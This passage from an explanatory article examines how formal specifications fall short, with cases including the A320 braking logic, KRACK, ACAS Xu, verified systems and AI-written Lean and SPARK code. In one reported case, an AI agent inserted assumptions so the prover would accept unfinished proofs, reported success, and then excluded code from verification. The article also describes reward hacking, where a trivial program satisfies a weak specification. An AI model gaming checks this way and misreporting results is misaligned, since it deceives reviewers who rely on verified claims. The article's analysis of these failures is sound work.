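where f is a program, x is an input, and P and Q are the two specifications. Suppose each specification demands something impossible for at least one input. Then no program satisfies P for all inputs, and none satisfies Q. Both sides of the arrow are false for every program, so the equivalence holds even if P is about sorting and Q is about dates. The Claude agent proved two such vacuous equivalences. Requiring P and Q to agree on each input separately would prevent this. In three other cases, an agent's specification matched a faulty reference because it contained the same mistake.

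When two fair readings of a description disagree, the disagreement shows exactly which input the description is unclear about, and the person who wrote it can decide which reading is right. This information is useful to someone writing a real specification, but a benchmark score doesn't include it.

### Comparing a task with its tests

Programming tasks often come with two statements of what someone wants, a description and a set of tests. If they conflict, a coding agent may satisfy the tests by doing something the description forbids. Biyani and Dvijotham (2026), in *SpecGuard*, look for such conflicts before the agent starts. One model reads the description and the code, but not the tests, and writes a specification in Lean. The same model separately formalizes the tests and then writes a connector that matches the two. When they conflict, Lean checks a proof that no program f can satisfy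 both:

¬∃f (Spec(f) ∧ Test(f)).

This resembles a realizability check, except that it compares two separate formalizations. To measure its accuracy, Biyani and Dvijotham altered the tests for 349 tasks from SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, to contradict the task descriptions. They compared SpecGuard with a panel of language-model judges, using GPT-5.6 Sol for both.

| | SpecGuard | Judges |
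|---|---|---|
| Conflict found | 57.0% | 60.2% |
| Conflict missed, task cleared | 8.1% | 39.8% |
| Inconclusive | 34.9% | 0% |
| False alarms on unaltered tasks | 6.0% | 2.3% |

SpecGuard's miss rate is almost five times lower than the judges' because it marks some tasks inconclusive, whereas the judges cleared every task in which they saw no conflict. The judges found slightly more conflicts, with fewer false alarms. A team that held back SpecGuard's inconclusive tasks as well as the ones it flagged would stop about 92% of the conflicts, along with about 24% of the sound tasks.

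SpecGuard's other advantage is that most of its conflict verdicts, covering 51.1% of the altered tasks, come with a proof. Each proof applies only to the formalizations. Biyani and Dvijotham examined 60 proven conflicts from four models and judged 52 of the formalizations faithful, 2 weak and 6 spurious. In the spurious cases, the proof was valid but established nothing about the actual task. They also examined 99 incorrect verdicts and traced 69% to errors in the connector and none to Lean's proof checking.

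The evaluation also included 22 conflicts that arose naturally in public software projects. SpecGuard found nine, eight with a proof, wrongly cleared one, and was inconclusive on twelve. The sample is small, but it suggests that the tool finds a smaller share of real conflicts than of artificial ones.

### Requirements nobody wrote

These checks are much better at finding errors in a requirement than at detecting that a requirement is missing. When engineers at CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, applied formal verification to control software, incomplete requirements were the discrepancy they found most often. A formula can be satisfiable, realizable and faithful to its sentence even if the sentence omits what should happen when a sensor fails. Two independent translations of that sentence may agree because both omit the sensor failure.

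Sometimes a comparison does reveal the gap, because one translator fills it and the other doesn't. In 51 of the 349 SWE-bench tasks, the altered test concerned behavior that the description never specified. Biyani and Dvijotham consider "inconclusive" the right answer for such tasks, and SpecGuard gave it in 56.9% of runs. In another 32.0%, it produced a proof of conflict, so the generated specification must have included a requirement missing from the description, perhaps inferred from the existing code. That requirement may have been sensible, but only the person who set the task could confirm it.

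## Systems that met their specification and still failed

A missing requirement can go unnoticed until the system is in use. In each case below, the system met its specification, or researchers had proved a property of an important part of it, yet it still had a serious fault. These cases drew attention because something failed, so they show how specifications can fall short but can't be used to estimate how often this happens.

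### A sensor condition in place of a landing

On September 14, 1993, a Lufthansa Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw in heavy rain, ran off the end of the runway and hit an embankment. Two people died. For the first nine seconds after the right wheels touched down, neither the thrust reversers nor the spoilers (wing panels that reduce lift) deployed.

Spoilers are dangerous in flight, so the aircraft extended them only when its sensors indicated a landing. In simplified form, the rule was

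G(spoilers → (load_L ∧ load_R) ∨ (spin_L ∧ spin_R)).

Here load_L is true when the left main landing gear carries at least 6,300 kg, enough to compress its shock absorber, and spin_L is true when the left wheels turn faster than 72 knots. The reversers required weight on both sides. The pilot had banked the aircraft against a crosswind, so it landed on its right wheels alone, and neither condition could hold until the left wheels came down. The wheel brakes, which depended on wheel speed, took about four seconds more to engage.

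Without the delay, the aircraft could probably have stopped on the runway. At first contact it was moving at 87 m/s and had about 2,030 meters of runway left. At the average deceleration it later achieved, about 2.1 m/s², it would have needed about 1,800 meters to stop. By the time the left wheels touched down, it needed about 1,500 meters and had 1,275. The first estimate is rough because the brakes might have worked less well with only one side of the aircraft on the ground. The official investigation mainly blamed the crew, who landed too fast with a tailwind above the aircraft's limit and could still have aborted the landing.

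The braking logic worked as designed, but the requirement was wrong because it treated a sensor condition as equivalent to being on the ground.

Ladkin's *Airbus A320 Braking as Predicate-Action Diagrams*, written after the accident, translates the flight manual's description of the brakes into diagrams with a formal meaning. It recommends listing every variable that represents a condition in the outside world and adding a separate variable for what the sensors report. With both variables in a model, an analyst can search for a trace in which the aircraft has been on the ground for several seconds and the sensors still don't indicate it, such as a crosswind landing on the wheels of one side. Finding this trace wouldn't have determined the right fix, because loosening the sensor condition makes the spoilers more likely to extend in the air.

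### Two proofs with a gap between them

WPA2 is a security protocol for Wi-Fi. A device and a router first perform a handshake to agree on a secret key, then use the key to encrypt their traffic. *Key Reinstallation Attacks* (Vanhoef and Piessens, 2017) showed that an attacker could defeat this encryption. Yet researchers had already proved that the handshake kept the key secret and that the encryption protocol was secure, as Vanhoef (2017) notes in the paper's slides.

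The encryption protocol numbers its messages and is secure only if it never uses a number twice with the same key. Installing a key resets the count. Under some conditions a device could install the same key again and reuse numbers, which allowed an attacker to decrypt messages without learning the key.

In the language of contracts, the encryption protocol assumed that numbers never repeat, and the handshake guaranteed that the key stays secret. No component guaranteed what the encryption assumed. The missing requirement is short:

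∀k G(Install(k) → ¬O Install(k)),

where O means "at some earlier point". It allows a device to install each key only once.

The KRACK attack didn't refute either proof. *Formal Methods and the KRACK Vulnerability*, a post by the formal verification company Galois, explains that the proofs intentionally left out the behavior in which the flaw appeared. It also criticizes researchers who announce that they have "proved this protocol secure" when their theorem covers less. Readers may then stop looking for flaws in what the theorem leaves out.

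Checking the missing requirement took a model in which installing a key was an event. *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2* (Cremers, Kiesl and Medinger, 2020) presents the first model detailed enough to reveal the attacks. It combines the handshakes, a power-saving mode and the encryption. It also drops the common assumption that nobody can read an encrypted message without the key, which would have made reusing a number look harmless.

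The model was vulnerable to the attacks without countermeasures, but Cremers and colleagues proved that certain countermeasures keep the keys secret. Informal arguments had been less reliable. In 2018, Vanhoef and Piessens found ways around both their own first countermeasures and the slightly different one in the Wi-Fi standard.

### Checking the network instead of the flight

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. In an early prototype, 45 small neural networks replaced a lookup table about 1,000 times their size. Once a second, one of the networks receives the positions and speeds of two aircraft and recommends a weak or strong turn to either side, or no turn.

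These networks became a standard test for verification tools. Most researchers checked properties of a single output, such as that the network commands a turn if another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching. But commanding a turn doesn't guarantee that the aircraft will miss each other, because that also depends on their speeds and on later commands.

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analyzed the networks together with the motion of the aircraft. They rounded positions, speeds and headings so that each network had a finite number of possible inputs, then divided all near-collisions (aircraft less than 500 feet apart horizontally, with no vertical separation) into about 1.27 million groups. From each group they worked backward one second at a time, running the networks to find which earlier states would have produced the necessary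 command. If no earlier states remained, that group of near-collisions was impossible. If they reached a state with the aircraft more than 60,760 feet apart, where encounters begin, they had found an unsafe encounter. They then replayed it without rounding to check that the rounding hadn't caused it.

The search usually found a genuine unsafe encounter in less than a minute, even though the analysis assumed perfect sensors, immediate turns and another aircraft flying straight at constant speed. In one encounter, the drone was already moving away from the other aircraft's path when the system turned it back.

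In another, the command switched from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the near-collision, just as the angle to the other aircraft passed from −180° to 180°. These angles describe the same direction, but the network receives two very different numbers. Bak and Tran consider this jump a likely cause. Checking either command separately wouldn't have revealed the problem.

Random simulation found some failures but missed others. Batches of 1.5 million simulated encounters averaged 17 near-collisions when the aircraft stayed at the same altitude, or about one in 88,000 encounters. When the aircraft's vertical separation was changing, they averaged 0.07, so most batches would have contained none.

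Bak and Tran also proved that the version with rounding was safe if the drone flew at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. They found a near-collision in the original version at 964 feet per second. The proof relies on the same ideal assumptions and checks the distance only once a second. It would apply to a real aircraft only if the aircraft also rounded its inputs. The unsafe encounters were found in an early prototype and don't show that later versions have the same fault.

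### Bugs at the edge of the proof

A verified program still depends on unverified software around it. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three research prototypes that keep data consistent across several computers. They found 16 bugs:

| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 2 | Nothing required the system to carry out each request exactly once |
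| Verification tools | 3 | If the prover crashed, a build tool reported that the program was correct |
| Code connecting the verified program to the network and disk | 11 | A duplicated network message could replace newer data with older data |
| Verified protocols | 0 | |

To demonstrate the first specification bug, Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines of code so that the system no longer recognized duplicate requests. The altered program still passed verification. The system's developers agreed that the specification didn't cover duplicates but didn't consider this a bug, because their definition of the property they had proved differed from the usual one. An application that relied on the usual definition could still have gone wrong.

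The other specification bug was an assertion that repeated the condition of the branch containing it, so it was always true. Vacuity checks are meant to catch this kind of mistake.

Fonseca and colleagues also automated this kind of mutation test with a program that disables random pieces of code and reruns the verifier. It needed an average of 18 attempts to find a change that turned off duplicate detection for one function, 377 for a second and 8,015 for a third. Their full set of tests detects 13 of the 16 bugs, but they designed the tests after finding those bugs, so this doesn't show how many new bugs the tests would catch.

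A more recent example is lean-zip, a compression program that AI agents wrote and verified in the language Lean. One of its main theorems guarantees that compressing and then decompressing any data smaller than a gigabyte returns the original. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an April 2026 test in which another AI agent fuzzed the code, meaning it ran the program on huge numbers of altered inputs to try to make it fail. After about 105 million runs, the agent had found no memory fault in the verified code.

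It did find two other bugs. The part of lean-zip that reads archive files had no theorems, and it crashed on a 156-byte file marked as containing several exabytes of data. The second bug was in Lean's runtime, the software that every Lean program needs to run. To reserve space for n bytes, the runtime added 24 to n. If n was close to the largest 64-bit number, the sum wrapped around to a small number, and the runtime reserved far too little memory. A fix was pending when the post appeared.

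A list of every module that reads untrusted files and has no theorem would have included the archive reader. It wouldn't have revealed the runtime bug, because proofs about Lean programs assume the runtime is correct. The result for the verified code is also limited, because fuzzing mainly detects crashes and memory faults. The theorem about compression doesn't address these, and Lean's type system may be a major reason for their absence.

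### Correct proofs, wrong results

*The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes security software that AI agents wrote and verified in SPARK, a programming language designed for proofs. One program implements FrodoKEM, a key-agreement method meant to resist quantum computers. Its encoder always packed two bits into each coefficient, which is correct only for the smallest of the standard's parameter sets. The encoder passed every proof and the official test cases for the smallest set, but the test cases for the larger sets exposed the error.

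Philipp calls this a correct proof of a wrong specification. More precisely, the proof showed only that the encoder had no run-time errors, such as overflow or reading outside an array. The specification did not define what the encoder should compute, so a program that computed the wrong thing without crashing satisfied it.

Another agent-written program implemented the remote-login protocol SSH but swapped two fields when it calculated its encryption keys. It passed every proof and appeared to complete the handshake. But when it connected to OpenSSH, an independent implementation, the first encrypted message failed. Testing the program against a copy of itself would probably have missed the error, because both copies would have calculated the same wrong keys.

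These proofs took little human time. Philipp estimates that a junior developer took six weeks to write and verify a comparable version of FrodoKEM, whereas the agent needed about six hours of human supervision. As proofs take less human effort, comparing the specification with the standard becomes a larger share of the remaining work.

### Optimizing against a weak specification

An agent can also make a proof succeed by changing what it has to prove. When one of Philipp's agents couldn't complete some proofs, it inserted statements telling the prover to assume the missing facts, and then reported success. A human reviewer noticed. After Philipp prohibited such assumptions, the agent excluded code from verification in many places. He couldn't ban exclusions entirely, because some code, such as the part that handles network connections, needs them.

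Training can produce the same problem without any change to the specification. Suppose developers reward a model whenever a verifier accepts its sorting program, but the specification requires only that the output be in order, not that it contain the same items as the input. A program that always returns an empty list meets the specification and receives the full reward. It is also much easier to write and verify than a real sorting program, so training is likely to favor it. Learned judges have the same weakness under optimization, but here the verifier is correct to accept the program because it satisfies the formula.

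A vacuity check wouldn't catch this fault, because the requirement rules out some outputs. Developers can instead try a few useless programs on each specification before training, such as one that returns nothing and one that returns its input unchanged. Returning the input unchanged would satisfy lean-zip's theorem about compressing and decompressing, although lean-zip has further proofs about the compression format. Where the complete requirement is hard to state, developers can keep some tests out of training, as they can with learned judges.

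### How well the verified parts held up

Fonseca and colleagues searched for errors in the verified protocols for more than eight months and found none. They also sampled a year of bug reports from four widely used systems that nobody had verified. Of 555 bugs, 12 were in the protocols, with at least one in each system. The researchers warn against comparing total bug counts, because the unverified systems are much larger and have many more users. But the absence of protocol errors is good evidence that verification works, since such protocols are notoriously hard to implement correctly.

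Compilers show a similar pattern. Fonseca and colleagues cite a study by Yang and colleagues that found more than 325 bugs in 11 compilers, including 11 bugs in the verified compiler CompCert. According to the post about lean-zip, CompCert's bugs were in unverified code, and its verified optimization steps had none.

Fonseca and colleagues explain that a verified component can violate a property only if its developers make a mistake in the program and a matching mistake, in the specification or the verifier, that hides the first. This protection is weaker when one AI agent writes both the program and the specification, because a single misreading of the standard can cause both mistakes.
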